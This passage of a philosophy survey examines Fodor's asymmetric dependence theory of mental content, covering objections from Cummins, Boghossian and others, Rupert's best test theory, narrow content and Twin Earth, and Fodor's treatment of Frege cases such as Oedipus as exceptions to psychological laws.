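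The question about Fido brings D to mind because D is the symbol that dogs cause. If dogs caused a different symbol, the question would bring that one to mind instead. But someone who has never heard the name "Fido" can still think of a dog when she sees one. So the question's power to cause D depends on dogs' power to cause it, and not the reverse.

The theory also answers the disjunction problem. Suppose it is a law that dogs cause D, and also a law that things that are dogs or foxes cause D. If the law about dogs fails, the law about dogs-or-foxes fails too, because foxes cause D only by resembling dogs. If the thinker learns to recognise foxes, the law about dogs-or-foxes fails, but the law about dogs still holds. So D means *dog*. A symbol that meant *A or B* would have two kinds of cause, neither of which depended on the other.

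Condition 3 excludes historical dependence because of cases like Pavlov's. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell does so because it used to salivate at food. The bell's effect depends historically on the food's effect and not the reverse, but salivation does not mean *food*. Or suppose that someone came to apply D to dogs only through observing foxes. If historical dependence counted, D would mean *fox*. Fodor therefore required that if the connection between dogs and D failed now, the connection between foxes and D would fail at the same moment.

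Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II*, finds this condition ad hoc. He imagines a tribe that needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare there that the children practise on shrews. One child, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and would not recognise one. The tribe trains her on shrews only because it wants mice, and she would respond to mice only because she has practised on shrews, so each connection depends historically on the other. Cummins says that her symbol nevertheless means *mouse*, because she knows that mice work in the potion and shrews do not. Setting history aside, as Fodor would, does not seem to help, since her present dispositions do not favour mice over shrews either. A defender could reply that her symbol is complex and amounts to something like *the animal that works in the potion*. Cummins doubts this, because he thinks one could invent a similar story about a symbol as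 simple as one for the colour puce.

### Is the dependence asymmetric?

Cummins has a more general objection, which applies even when someone has seen plenty of mice. Let M be a symbol that ought to mean *mouse*. Mice cause M because they have a certain look and things with that look cause M. Shrews cause M because they have the same look. For M to mean *mouse*, the first of these statements has to be true and the second false:

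- If mice didn't cause M, shrews wouldn't either.
- If shrews didn't cause M, mice wouldn't either.

Each animal's connection to M has two stages, one from the animal to the look and one from the look to M. If the look stops causing M, neither animal causes it, and both statements are true. If one animal stops producing the look, the other still causes M, and both statements are false. To get the right result, we have to suppose that the look no longer causes M when we ask about mice, but that shrews no longer produce the look when we ask about shrews. Cummins admits that Fodor could simply add this rule to the theory, but it is hard to believe that M means *mouse* because of such a rule.

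Boghossian quotes a more careful statement of Fodor's, which compares possible situations by how close they are to the actual one. Applied to mice, it requires that some situation in which only mice cause M be closer to ours than any in which something else causes M and mice do not. This does not clearly answer Cummins. Only mice would cause M if people learned to tell shrews from mice, but only shrews would if a disease disfigured all the mice, and it is unclear why the second situation should be further from ours than the first. Fodor preferred to avoid such comparisons and to treat the dependence of one law on another as basic. But as Boghossian complains, he gave no account of what that dependence is, so we can rely on little besides our judgements about examples to decide when it holds.

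Those judgements vary. Putnam notes that people who pretend to be soldiers cause others to use the word "soldier", as real soldiers do. The theory requires it to be false that real soldiers would lose this effect if pretenders lost it. But as long as "soldier" keeps its meaning, people who say that they are soldiers will lead others to use the word. So the closest situation in which pretenders lack this effect may be one in which the word means something else, and real soldiers would lack the effect there too. The dependence would then run in both directions. Fodor might count a situation in which people can always spot a pretender as closer, but Putnam thinks that such a situation is very far from the actual one.

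*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* makes what may be the most damaging version of the objection. It argues that Fodor cannot just describe a hypothetical symbol that meets his conditions, because the laws about people's actual symbols have to depend on each other in the right way, and they generally don't. Dogs cause D through a mechanism with a part that D's other causes do not use. If that part failed, dogs would stop causing D but the other causes would not. Someone who lost the ability to recognise dogs by any of her senses, for instance, could still know what sort of animal people call Fido, and being asked would still make her think of a dog. Fodor's condition therefore seems to fail for one of the examples that made it attractive.

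Direct stimulation of the brain has a similar effect. If D is a pattern of activity in some neurons, a well-placed electrode could produce it whether or not dogs could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this 1994 objection to Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa. If electrodes could produce nearly any brain state, nearly every symbol would have a cause that does not depend on its proper cause. Condition 2 would then almost never hold, and the theory would explain nothing about actual brains.

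### Does the dependence come from meaning?

Fodor needs to explain why foxes can produce a chemical event in someone's brain only because dogs can. He cannot give the obvious answer, that D means *dog* and people sometimes mistake foxes for dogs, because the dependence has to explain what D means. Several critics made this charge in the 1990s. It is easy to reason in this circular way without noticing. Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, states the theory as allowing other things to cause a symbol only if there is an independent "semantic relation" between the symbol and its proper cause, but the theory needs that relation to be causal.

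The charge is weaker for foxes than for the question about Fido. Foxes cause D because they look like dogs, and we can describe the shared look, and the brain's response to it, without mentioning meaning. (But as Cummins showed, a shared look does not by itself make the dependence run in only one direction.) The question causes D because the hearer understands the words and knows something about pets' names, so the dependence in this case is hard to explain without mentioning content.

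A closely related worry is that physicists need a great deal of theory to detect protons, so the connection between protons and their symbol for protons depends on beliefs that already have content. In a passage that Cummins quotes, Fodor replies that a theory of content can say that the symbol means *proton* because it is reliably connected to protons, without saying how the mind maintains the connection. This keeps the definition free of semantic words, but Cummins compares it to explaining temperature by a stuff called caloric, and then identifying caloric as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. The definition of caloric is not circular, but it does not tell us what caloric is. Similarly, if mental representations maintain the connection between protons and the symbol, we cannot explain what representation is by pointing to the connection.

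### Between the dog and the symbol

A dog causes D through light, sound or smell, and a causal theory has to explain why D does not mean one of these. Suppose for simplicity that dogs cause D only by producing a single pattern on the retina. If the pattern stopped causing D, dogs would stop causing D too. But if dogs came to look different, they would stop causing D while the pattern would still cause it. The dogs' connection to D therefore depends on the pattern's, and not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions D means the pattern rather than dogs.

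Fodor replied that there is no such single pattern. In a passage Boghossian quotes, Fodor says that a whiff or glimpse of a cow can be enough to make a suitably informed observer think of one. Given the right background beliefs, almost any stimulation might do the same. The list of patterns would therefore be endless, and Fodor held that a simple symbol cannot mean an endless list of alternatives. Boghossian has doubts about this reply but accepts it for the sake of argument. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, challenge both of Fodor's reasons for denying that symbols mean sensory stimulations.

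Even if the reply succeeds in showing that D does not mean a pattern of stimulation, it does not show that D means *dog*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that once there are many patterns, there may be no connection on which all the others depend. If any one pattern stopped causing D, dogs would still cause D through the others. And if dogs no longer produced the patterns, each pattern would still cause D. The conditions would then give D no content.

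Boghossian also uses Fodor's point about background beliefs against him. Someone who sees a currawong, and believes there are no currawongs in Australia, may conclude that it is a magpie. Boghossian argues that if the right beliefs can connect almost any stimulus to almost any thought, nobody could ever be in a position to say, without mentioning content, in what situations only magpies would cause thoughts of magpies. He also argues that Fodor's theory needs such situations after all, because it implies that a symbol means whatever causes it in the closest situation where only one kind of thing does. Fodor answered that these situations break actual laws, so his theory does not require them to be physically possible. Boghossian grants this, but does not think it affects his objections.

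### Things that nobody can tell apart

The word "jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a time when nobody could tell them apart, even by chemical tests. Let J be the symbol that both minerals caused. Anything that stopped one from causing J would have stopped the other too, so the dependence was symmetric and J meant neither mineral. On this reading of the conditions, J also did not mean *jade*, the kind that includes both minerals, because the dependence between jade and each mineral was symmetric too. If jade had stopped causing J, each mineral would have stopped causing it, and if either mineral had stopped, jade would have stopped as well.

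To handle some cases of this kind, Fodor added the condition that S means X only if some Xs have actually caused S. This excludes an indistinguishable liquid on a distant planet from the meaning of our symbol for water, because that liquid has never caused anyone here to think anything. The condition does not help with jade, because both minerals have caused J.

Boghossian argues that the condition is not enough even for water. He imagines a liquid, ABC, that behaves differently from water only inside black holes, where no human could survive to measure it. Suppose that our lakes and rivers contain traces of ABC. Then ABC has sometimes caused thoughts of water, so it meets the condition about history. People cannot get into any situation in which H2O would cause such a thought and ABC would not. So the theory implies that the symbol means *H2O or ABC*. But most of us would say that ABC is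 an impurity in water, just as iron pyrites is an impurity in gold. The theory wrongly makes what people can think about depend on what they can tell apart.

The condition about history also makes it harder to explain concepts with no instances. Fodor's original theory could treat a symbol for unicorns like any other, because there can be a law about what unicorns would cause even if there are none. If a unicorn must actually have caused the symbol, no simple symbol can mean *unicorn*, so thoughts of unicorns must use a complex one, perhaps made up of symbols for horses and horns. Boghossian sees no reason to think that every concept with no instances is complex.

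### Laws and individuals

Laws connect properties. Being a unicorn is a property, so there might be a law that unicorns would cause a certain symbol. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no law connects a symbol with an individual. Its example is Vulcan, a planet that does not exist, but the same point applies to Venus. It is therefore unclear how Fodor's first condition could apply to either of the astronomer's symbols in Frege's puzzle.

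The relevant property might be that of being Venus, though that is an odd property to find in a law. Even if a law can include it, being Hesperus and being Phosphorus are the same property, so the astronomer's two symbols have the same content. Asymmetric dependence is supposed to separate a symbol's proper cause from its other causes, but here both symbols have the same proper cause. Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, argues more generally that two or more simple symbols may each have a lawful connection to a single property, and treats this as a separate problem for theories like Fodor's.

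Alternatively, the property might be that of being the brightest planet in the evening sky. The astronomer's other symbol would then involve a different property, so the two beliefs would differ in content. But the first symbol would no longer mean Venus in particular. If Jupiter were the brightest planet one evening, the astronomer would be right to apply it to Jupiter. This brings back the idea that a name is short for a description, which Kripke had argued against.

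### Rupert's best test theory

Robert Rupert proposed another causal theory in 1999. His best test theory covers simple symbols for natural kinds, such as dogs or gold, when the thinker has no prior intention about what the symbol should refer to. Such a symbol refers to the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains efficiency with an imaginary record of someone's encounters with three kinds of thing, and counts how often each kind triggered a particular symbol:

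| Kind | Encounters | Times it triggered the symbol | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| K2 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| K3 | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The symbol refers to K2, because every encounter with K2 triggered it. K1 triggered the symbol four times and K2 only three, but only because the person came across K1 more often. When K1 or K3 triggers the symbol, the person has made a mistake.

This gives a simple answer to the disjunction problem. *Dog or fox at dusk* is not a natural kind, so D cannot refer to it. Dogs trigger D in most conditions and foxes do so only in the dark, so dogs have the higher rate if the thinker has seen enough foxes in daylight. The theory also avoids doubtful comparisons between possible situations, because it counts only what has actually happened to the thinker. An electrode that could trigger D does not affect what D refers to for someone who has never had one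 in her brain. A drug such as LSD probably triggers so many different symbols that it has a low rate for each.

Counting actual encounters also causes problems. In the table, if the person met K2 twice more and it didn't trigger the symbol either time, its rate would fall to three in five, or 60 per cent, and the symbol would then refer to K1. If a thinker has seen only one fox, at dusk, and took it for a dog, the rate for foxes is 100 per cent. If even one dog has failed to trigger D, the theory then implies that D refers to foxes and that she made no error in applying it to the fox. Perhaps the theory could require a minimum number of encounters, but it would be hard to choose that number without already knowing what the symbol ought to refer to.

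Questions are another problem. A small child may think of pigs whenever someone asks her which animal goes "oink, oink", but fail to recognise some of the pigs she sees, so the question would trigger her symbol for pigs at a higher rate than pigs do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that questions may well be a natural kind, in which case the symbol would refer to the question. Patterns of stimulation also trigger D at least as efficiently as dogs do, because a dog can trigger D only through some pattern. Rupert can exclude the patterns if they are not natural kinds, but then he relies on the restriction to natural kinds rather than on efficiency.

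That restriction also leaves out individuals, so the theory as it stands does not cover symbols for Venus. One could try counting encounters with individuals in the same way. Venus might then have the highest rate for both the symbol the astronomer uses in the evening and the one he uses in the morning. Both symbols would refer to Venus, and the count would not distinguish their contents.

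## 1987–1990: Fodor's first answer, narrow content

The causal theories described so far give the astronomer's two symbols for Venus the same content, because Venus is the proper cause of both. In *Psychosemantics*, where he introduced asymmetric dependence, Fodor added a second kind of content, called narrow content, that depends only on what is inside the thinker. Ordinary content, which fixes what a thought refers to and when it is true, is called broad content. Fodor wanted both because of an earlier view about what psychologists can study.

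### Thinking responds to form

Fodor set out this view in *Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology*, a 1980 paper that Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. He started from the idea that thinking is computation and so responds only to the form of mental symbols, not to what they refer to or whether they are true. He called this the formality condition. His example was a program by Terry Winograd that could stack simulated blocks on request, report where they were and discuss what it had done. Winograd had arranged the machine's memory as if the blocks were real, so all the program's "beliefs" were false, but it ran just as it would have with real blocks.

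If minds work in this way, a psychologist who wants to explain what people do can ignore whether the world is as they think it is. This is methodological solipsism, a phrase Fodor took from Hilary Putnam. Fodor was only saying what psychologists should leave out. He didn't hold the solipsist view that nothing exists outside one's own mind, and he didn't doubt that people think about real things. He accepted that psychologists would have to leave out a lot. Knowing and seeing depend on the world, because nobody can know what is false or see what is not there, so on his view there can be no psychology of either.

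Fodor's main evidence was that people's behaviour depends on how they think of things. If John wants to meet a woman who lives next door but believes she is in Latvia, he will not call on his neighbour. Oedipus courted Jocasta while he thought of her as Jocasta, but thinking of her as his mother had very different effects. Similarly, Fodor said, believing something of the Morning Star differs from believing it of the Evening Star. The two beliefs can have different effects because they involve symbols with different forms.

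Thoughts with the same form can still differ in content. When Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill", their thoughts have the same form, but Sam's may be true and Misha's false. Fodor's solution was to classify thoughts by form to explain behaviour, and partly by reference to determine whether people believe the same thing.

Fodor was also pessimistic about a science of how thoughts relate to things. Its laws would have to describe salt as NaCl, not as "what Granny likes with her herring", so psychologists would have to wait until the other sciences were finished. Seven years later he gave an account of this relation, asymmetric dependence, which states a condition on the laws but does not specify them.

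### Twin Earth

Putnam's best-known argument about reference dates from 1975. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* sets it in 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water. Twin Earth is a planet exactly like Earth except that XYZ, the imaginary liquid that came up in Fodor's criticism of Dretske, fills the lakes and falls as rain. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact duplicate, Twin Oscar, on Twin Earth. The argument is:

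1. Oscar and Twin Oscar are the same on the inside.
2. Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O, because that is the stuff he and his neighbours have been calling "water", even though none of them knows its structure.
3. Twin Oscar's word refers to XYZ. He has never seen H2O, talked about it or had anything to do with it.
4. So what is inside a speaker does not fix what his words refer to.

Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". (Oscar's body is mostly water, so strictly he could not have a duplicate on a planet without any, but Putnam had other examples that avoid this problem, such as one that switches beeches and elms.) Other philosophers soon applied the argument to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet, and Twin Oscar has a belief that plays the same role in his life but is about XYZ.

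Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that what a person believes can also depend on how other people use words. A man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh is wrong, because arthritis affects only the joints. If his community had also used the word "arthritis" for ailments outside the joints, he could have been the same on the inside but had a different belief, which might have been true.

Gabriel Segal does not accept these conclusions. He points out that people have reasoned about witches and phlogiston, and acted on that reasoning, although their concepts referred to nothing. He suggests that even when a concept refers to a real kind, the content that explains behaviour may not depend on the environment.

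Twin Earth reverses Frege's puzzle. The two Oscars are internally alike but think about different things, whereas the astronomer thinks about one thing using two internally different symbols. A theory that explains the first case may therefore fail to explain the second.

### Why duplicates should have the same psychology

In 1987 Fodor accepted that ordinary content is broad, but he thought psychologists needed a different kind. He argued that sciences classify things by their causal powers and that duplicates have the same causal powers, so psychology should count Oscar and Twin Oscar as being in the same state. When they ask for water, Oscar gets H2O and Twin Oscar gets XYZ, but only because they are in different places. Oscar would get XYZ too if he asked on Twin Earth. For Fodor, causal powers should be compared in the same circumstances, just as we do not call someone weak for failing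 to lift a chair that is nailed to the floor.

A critic can reply that the two men do different things even when they make the same sounds. Suppose XYZ boils at 101°C. When each man utters "Water boils at 100°C", Oscar says something true and Twin Oscar says something false. Fodor answered that by this reasoning even their brain states would differ in causal powers, which he found grotesque. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) question this inference in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, their review of *Psychosemantics*. Oscar's brain state causes his utterance, and the utterance is true, but it does not obviously follow that the brain state caused him to say something true.

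Fodor later conceded that some relational properties, such as being a planet, do affect causal powers. He tried to explain why broad content is different, but Baker argues that his reasons either fail to exclude broad content or exclude every relational property. Egan, in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, also rejects the argument from causal powers, though she thinks the aims of psychology will probably lead psychologists to classify states as Fodor wanted. Egan's position seems safer. If there is no general rule that duplicates must have the same psychology, Twin Earth does not threaten explanations that use broad content, and any need for narrow content has to be shown in particular explanations.

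### Narrow content as a function

Fodor's proposal, which Stephen White had partly anticipated in 1982, was to treat narrow content as a function in the mathematical sense, a rule that assigns one output to each input. The inputs are contexts and the outputs are broad contents. Let W be the mental symbol that the two Oscars share. The narrow content of the thought that each would express with "Water is wet" includes these assignments:

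Earth → H2O is wet

Twin Earth → XYZ is wet

The word "I" works similarly. It refers to Sam when Sam says it and to Misha when Misha says it, but both follow the same rule. Oscar and Twin Oscar have the same narrow content because each would have had the other's broad content if he had been in the other's context. "Context" has to include the thinker's past. If Oscar moved to Twin Earth tonight, he would still be thinking about H2O tomorrow and would mistake the XYZ in his glass for water.

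Narrow content also looked like a way to deal with Frege cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Kripke's example of Pierre, who grows up in France believing what he expresses with "Londres est jolie". He moves to London, learns English without translating, and comes to believe that London is not pretty, never realising that London is Londres. His beliefs contradict each other, but he is no more irrational than Peter was about Paderewski. A natural suggestion is that the two beliefs have different narrow contents.

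But the function does not guarantee this. Let H be the symbol that the astronomer uses for the planet he sees in the evening, and P the symbol he uses for the planet he sees in the morning. Here is what each would refer to in three contexts:

| Context | H | P |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | Venus | Venus |
| Twin Earth | Twin Venus | Twin Venus |
| A world where Mars is the morning star | Venus | Mars |

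If we consider only Earth and Twin Earth, H and P have the same narrow content. The third context separates them only because we assume that evening sightings produce H and morning sightings produce P. This fact about how the symbols work inside the astronomer explains why the functions differ, and we need it before we can fill in the third row.

Fodor's definition also does not specify which contexts to include. Suppose we include all of them. Someone who knows that "gorse" and "furze" are two words for the same shrub may have a symbol for each. A community could use the words for two different shrubs, so his symbols would differ in narrow content too. Nearly any two symbols would then differ in narrow content, and we might as well say that the astronomer has two symbols, without mentioning functions.

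### Different beliefs with the same content

Fodor said something close to this in 1989, in "Substitution Arguments and the Individuation of Belief". Jacob (1993), in *Fodor, la psychologie scientifique*, explains the paper using the French novelist Romain Gary, who also published as Émile Ajar. In his example, François believes that Gary had a moustache but not that Ajar did. Fodor wanted to resist the argument from belief reports, which has the same form here as in the Lois Lane case. If a name's content were just its referent, replacing "Gary" with "Ajar" could not turn a true report about François into a false one, but it seems to.

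Fodor held on to the view that a name's content is just its referent. He treated belief as a relation with four places:

BEL(person, proposition, symbol, role)

The symbol is the mental sentence that expresses the proposition, and its role is the part it plays in the person's reasoning. François has one belief about Gary's moustache and lacks another, but both beliefs would have the same proposition as their content. They differ in their symbols, and perhaps in the roles of those symbols. So two beliefs can differ even if their contents are the same, and failures of substitution do not show that content is more than reference.

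Salmon's account has a similar structure, but he has to say that both reports about François are true, while Fodor can agree with ordinary speakers that the second is false. A report may specify only which proposition François believes. It is then true if he believes that proposition by means of some symbol, so we can swap the names. A report may also indicate which symbol he uses, through words that resemble it. If the second report is read this way, it is false, because "Ajar had a moustache" does not match any mental sentence that François accepts. How close the match must be depends on the purpose of the report. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor thought the standards for counting beliefs might be too vague and pragmatic for a science to use.

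Jacob argues that Fodor has saved his view of names by weakening the principle that the content of a whole depends on the contents of its parts. If the truth of a report depends on the form of a symbol in François's head, it no longer depends strictly on the referents of the words in the report. Fodor could reply that in such a report the name refers to the symbol as well as to the man. But Frege also thought that words change their reference after "believes", and Fodor would need to explain why his version does not reintroduce senses.

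Jacob also asks where the role belongs. Two people might each believe that a 400-kilogram bull is charging at them. One runs, but the other stays where she is because she believes that people trampled by bulls go straight to paradise. Their symbols may have the same form and content but different roles. Jacob argues that if the role affects what they do, a symbol's effects do not depend on its form alone, contrary to the 1980 paper. If the role is part of content, then content is more than reference. The first option seems less damaging than he suggests, because a symbol's effects depend on which other symbols are present, and a computation can respond to all of them by their form alone.

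### Why Fodor kept inferential role out of content

Many philosophers would choose the second option. They hold that a symbol has its content at least partly because of the inferences it enters into. This view works well for logical words. If someone infers A\*B from A and B, and infers each of A and B from A\*B, it is reasonable to say that "\*" means *and*. The view would also solve Frege's puzzle, because the astronomer infers from H, but not from P, that he can see the planet in the evening.

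Fodor's objection was that this leads to meaning holism, the view that the content of a belief depends on everything the thinker takes to be relevant to it:

1. Suppose that inferences determine content.
2. There is no principled way to say that some inferences matter to content and others do not.
3. So they all matter.
4. No two people accept all the same inferences.
5. So no two people share a content, except perhaps by accident.

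In his example, you may think that a certain critic's opinion is relevant to whether Maria Callas was a better singer than Renata Tebaldi, and Fodor may not. If every such difference affects what a person believes, you and he cannot both believe that Callas was better. Psychological laws cover everyone who shares a certain belief or desire, so if people could not share them, there would be no such laws. *Reference and Naturalism* describes the opposing view, which Fodor favoured, as atomism. On this view, a person could have one belief content and no others.

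Jones and colleagues reply that no actual holist holds such an extreme view. A more moderate holist says that people share a belief if the beliefs around it are similar enough. This makes it vague who believes what, but it is also vague when the ancestors of today's echidnas became echidnas, and biologists still find it useful to classify echidnas as a species. The comparison is fair to a point, but the holist has not explained what it is to share a belief, and we need to know that before we can count how many of the surrounding beliefs two people share.

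Fodor also objected to theories on which a thought's inferential role fixes one part of its content and its causal relations fix its reference. Twin Oscar's thought has the same role as Oscar's. If that role gives it the content that water is wet, it is true because H2O is wet, but its causal relations make it true because XYZ is wet. Jones and colleagues point out that Fodor had already provided a solution, since the role could instead fix a function from contexts to propositions, which would not conflict with the reference. His case against inferential role therefore rests mostly on holism, and critics later used that argument against his own account of mental symbols.

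### Saying what a narrow content is

Narrow content is hard to put into words. The content that the two Oscars' thoughts share is not that water is wet, since Twin Oscar does not think that, nor that XYZ is wet, since Oscar does not think that. Fodor admitted that narrow content was "radically inexpressible", but said we could "sneak up on" it by mentioning the sentence "Water is wet".

Jones and colleagues think Fodor could have given a better account of narrow content. In their bracket notation, a person "believes that [water is wet]" if he believes that water is wet or is an exact duplicate of someone who does. This lets psychologists state laws about what the Oscars share, but it does not help with Frege's puzzle. If broad content is only reference, everyone who believes that Hesperus is bright also believes that Phosphorus is bright, and vice versa. The same people and their duplicates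 therefore hold both bracketed beliefs, so those beliefs do not differ either.

One could instead describe what the Oscars have in mind as a clear, odourless liquid that fills the lakes around here. But "liquid" and "lake" may have broad contents too, and so may the words we would replace them with.

The other complaint is that narrow content is not really content. Content is supposed to make a thought true or false, but a narrow content has no truth conditions until we choose a context. Fodor said that in a sense his was a "no content" account of narrow content (quoted in Stich's *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*). Jones and colleagues compare his position to declaring victory and bringing the troops home. Fodor could reply that having truth conditions relative to a context is enough, as it is for the sentence "I am ill". But in *Psychosemantics* he had set out to show that a science could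 use beliefs much as common sense understands them, and he had listed being true or false as one of their essential properties.

By *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor had decided that psychology did not need narrow content. He still held, as Brook notes in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, that psychologists must appeal to beliefs and desires and that thinking is computation. But he had changed his view of the cases that seemed to require narrow content. He now argued that the laws of psychology need not cover Twin Earth because, as far as chemists know, nothing could be so much like water without being water. In the 1989 paper, he had already found a way to distinguish the astronomer's beliefs without distinguishing their contents. Frege cases do happen, though, so he still had to explain how laws that mention only what people's thoughts refer to could predict what those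 people do.

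## 1994–2002: Frege cases as exceptions to psychological laws

In Sophocles' play, Oedipus kills a quarrelsome traveller and later marries Jocasta, the widowed queen of Thebes. The traveller was his father, and Jocasta is his mother. Oedipus had wanted above all not to marry his mother, and when he learns who Jocasta is, he blinds himself and goes into exile.

In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor defended the view that psychological laws describe beliefs and desires only by what they refer to. His main example of a Frege case was Oedipus. Such laws do not distinguish between Oedipus wanting to marry Jocasta and wanting to marry his mother, because Jocasta is his mother. But it is hard to see how to explain what Oedipus did without that distinction. Fodor replied that the laws did not have to cover what Oedipus did.

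### The law that Oedipus seems to break

Aydede and Robbins (2001), in *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?*, set out the problem using a law that people rely on whenever they explain an action by a belief and a desire. The law is that, other things being equal, someone who desires that P and believes that he can bring it about that P will try to do so.

One can read this law in two ways. On the narrow reading, it matters how the person thinks of P, so we cannot replace "his mother" with "Jocasta" when we describe what Oedipus wants. On the broad reading, only what he is thinking about matters, so we can. The broad reading leads to a false prediction:

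1. Oedipus desires that he not marry his mother, and he believes that he can bring this about.
2. Jocasta is his mother, so he desires that he not marry Jocasta, and believes that he can bring this about.
3. So, other things being equal, he will try not to marry Jocasta.
4. But he tries to marry her, and does.

Oedipus also desires to marry Jocasta and believes that he can, so the law predicts that he will try to marry her too. A psychologist who knew only what his thoughts referred to would have to expect him to do both. On the narrow reading, the two desires are different, so it is not puzzling that he acts on one without noticing that he is frustrating the other.

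(Philosophers usually treat "Mother" in this example as a second name for Jocasta. If it meant *the woman who gave birth to me*, Oedipus's desire would involve a property that he does not think Jocasta has, and even a broad psychology could distinguish it from a desire about Jocasta. They also ignore the part of the myth in which Oedipus thinks that the queen of Corinth is his mother.)

Schneider, in *Direct Reference, Psychological Explanation, and Frege Cases*, reports a general view that Frege cases are a major problem for broad psychology, perhaps the main one, though she thinks it can be solved. Aydede and Robbins point out that Frege's followers have as much at stake as Fodor. One of the more pressing reasons for believing in senses is that we seem to need them to explain behavior. If laws about reference were enough to explain it, this reason would disappear.

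Brook and Stainton doubt that Fodor was entitled to assume that Oedipus's two symbols have the same content. If a symbol's content depends on what has caused it, the two may share their content because the same woman has caused both. But Fodor preferred the version on which content depends on what would cause a symbol, and Brook and Stainton cannot find a single disposition in Oedipus that would give both symbols the same content. Requiring a single disposition seems too strict, since two different dispositions could involve the same woman. But it is unclear whether a law can be about a particular woman, and if it cannot, Fodor's theory gives neither symbol a content.

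### Exceptions and counterexamples

Fodor replied that Oedipus is an exception to the law, not a counterexample. Almotahari and Gray (2020), in *Frege Cases and Bad Psychological Laws*, compare Oedipus to an albino raven, which does not falsify the claim that, other things being equal, ravens are black. They also note that Fodor quoted the proverb that hard cases make bad laws.

This reply may be too easy. If any awkward case can count as an exception, then a law that Fs cause Gs, other things being equal, means only that Fs cause Gs unless they don't. Fodor had made this point himself in 1990. Aydede and Robbins suggest that psychologists might limit exceptions to cases that are fairly rare and involve something pathological. Someone who wants a drink but does not reach for it because he has just had a stroke would qualify, but Oedipus would not, because nothing is wrong with how his mind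 works.

Fodor had given a more exact account of exceptions in 1991. Blanco Salgueiro, in *Información y computación en Fodor*, explains it with the example of poison. A poison has some chemical composition, which Fodor called the realizer of the property of being a poison. The composition kills only if further conditions hold, such as the absence of an antidote, and he called these conditions a completer. He could then distinguish three kinds of exception:

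- In a mere exception, the realizer is present but a completer is missing, as when someone has taken an antidote.
- In an absolute exception, nothing could complete that realizer for that law, but the same realizer does have completers for other laws.
- In the remaining kind, the supposed realizer has no completer for any law about the property.

Fodor thought a science could tolerate the first two kinds of exception but not the third. This limit keeps the law about poison from becoming empty. If a chemical were harmless in all conditions, there would be no reason to call it a poison whose effects always happened to be blocked.

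Blanco Salgueiro applies this account to Frege cases. The realizers of Oedipus's beliefs and desires are mental sentences. Suppose one of them means *I will not marry Mother*. If he also had *Jocasta is Mother*, he could derive *I will not marry Jocasta* and would behave as the broad law predicts. This identity sentence is part of the completer, and Oedipus is a mere exception because he lacks it.

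Blanco Salgueiro doubts that all missing completers should be treated alike. A man may stay home from a party because he has broken his leg, or because he does not realise that the woman he hopes to meet is the same woman he knows will be there. The broken leg prevents him from acting on his reasons for going, whereas in the second case he has no reason to go, as he sees things. We would normally say that psychology should explain the second case and can ignore the first.

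### Why every psychology was supposed to exclude Oedipus

Fodor therefore needed a reason to count Frege cases as exceptions, other than the trouble they caused for his view. He compared the connection between content and mental symbols with the connection between being a dollar bill and looking like one. Whether something is a dollar bill depends on where it came from, not on how it looks. But real bills generally look real and fakes are uncommon, partly because the police arrest counterfeiters. Gabriel Segal added that the Treasury withdraws worn bills so that real ones keep looking real. An economist can ignore the few fakes and worn bills that the police and the Treasury miss.

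Frege cases are like the worn bills, in that a thought has its usual content but its symbol does not have its usual effects. Brook and Stainton report that Fodor thought psychologists could ignore such cases as long as they were infrequent and, above all, unsystematic. The story of Oedipus seems to support him, because a man would need extraordinarily bad luck to marry his mother without knowing it.

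Fodor also argued that psychologists had to assume such cases were uncommon. If people usually failed to realise that two of their concepts referred to the same thing, someone could plan carefully, get exactly what he had aimed at, and find that it was also something he had wanted to avoid. Careful planning would then lead to satisfaction only by luck, which Fodor thought no serious psychology of beliefs and desires could accept.

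He turned this into a general principle, the Principle of Informational Equilibrium. People are normally in equilibrium with respect to the facts on which they act. This means that if they had all the relevant information, everything that God knows, they would normally still do the same thing. Oedipus was not in equilibrium when he married Jocasta, since one more fact would have stopped the wedding. Fodor derived the principle from three premises:

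1. You cannot choose A over B unless you believe that you would prefer A to B if you knew all the facts.
2. If an action succeeds, its success is an accident unless the beliefs behind it are true.
3. No psychology of beliefs and desires can treat the normal success of rational actions as an accident.

Suppose that Oedipus chooses to marry Jocasta. By the first premise, he believes that he would still prefer to marry her if he knew everything. That belief is false, so by the second premise an action based on it could succeed only by accident. By the third premise, psychologists have to assume that rational actions normally succeed, and not by accident. Fodor concluded that all psychologists have to treat Frege cases as aberrations, whether their laws are broad or narrow. If he was right, covering Oedipus's case is not an advantage of narrow laws.

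Fodor said he was arguing only that psychological laws may be broad for all anyone knows, not that they are. He therefore did not need to show that broad laws explain more than narrow ones, but he did need to answer the objection from Frege cases. His main attempt to do so was the argument for equilibrium.

### What "normally" means

Aydede and Robbins call someone a Frege patient if he has two concepts of one thing without realising it, and is apt to act on this ignorance in a way that puts his success at risk. Most people probably have pairs of concepts like this that never affect what they do. Oedipus is a Frege patient because his ignorance ruins him. Whether Fodor's principle excludes him depends on what "normally" means.

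It could mean *usually*. The principle would then be that most of the time when people act, more information would not change what they do. Aydede and Robbins find this plausible, but Oedipus satisfies it. Suppose he was ignorant of a relevant identity only when he killed his father and when he married his mother. On almost every other occasion he knew who and what he was dealing with, so he is a statistically normal agent.

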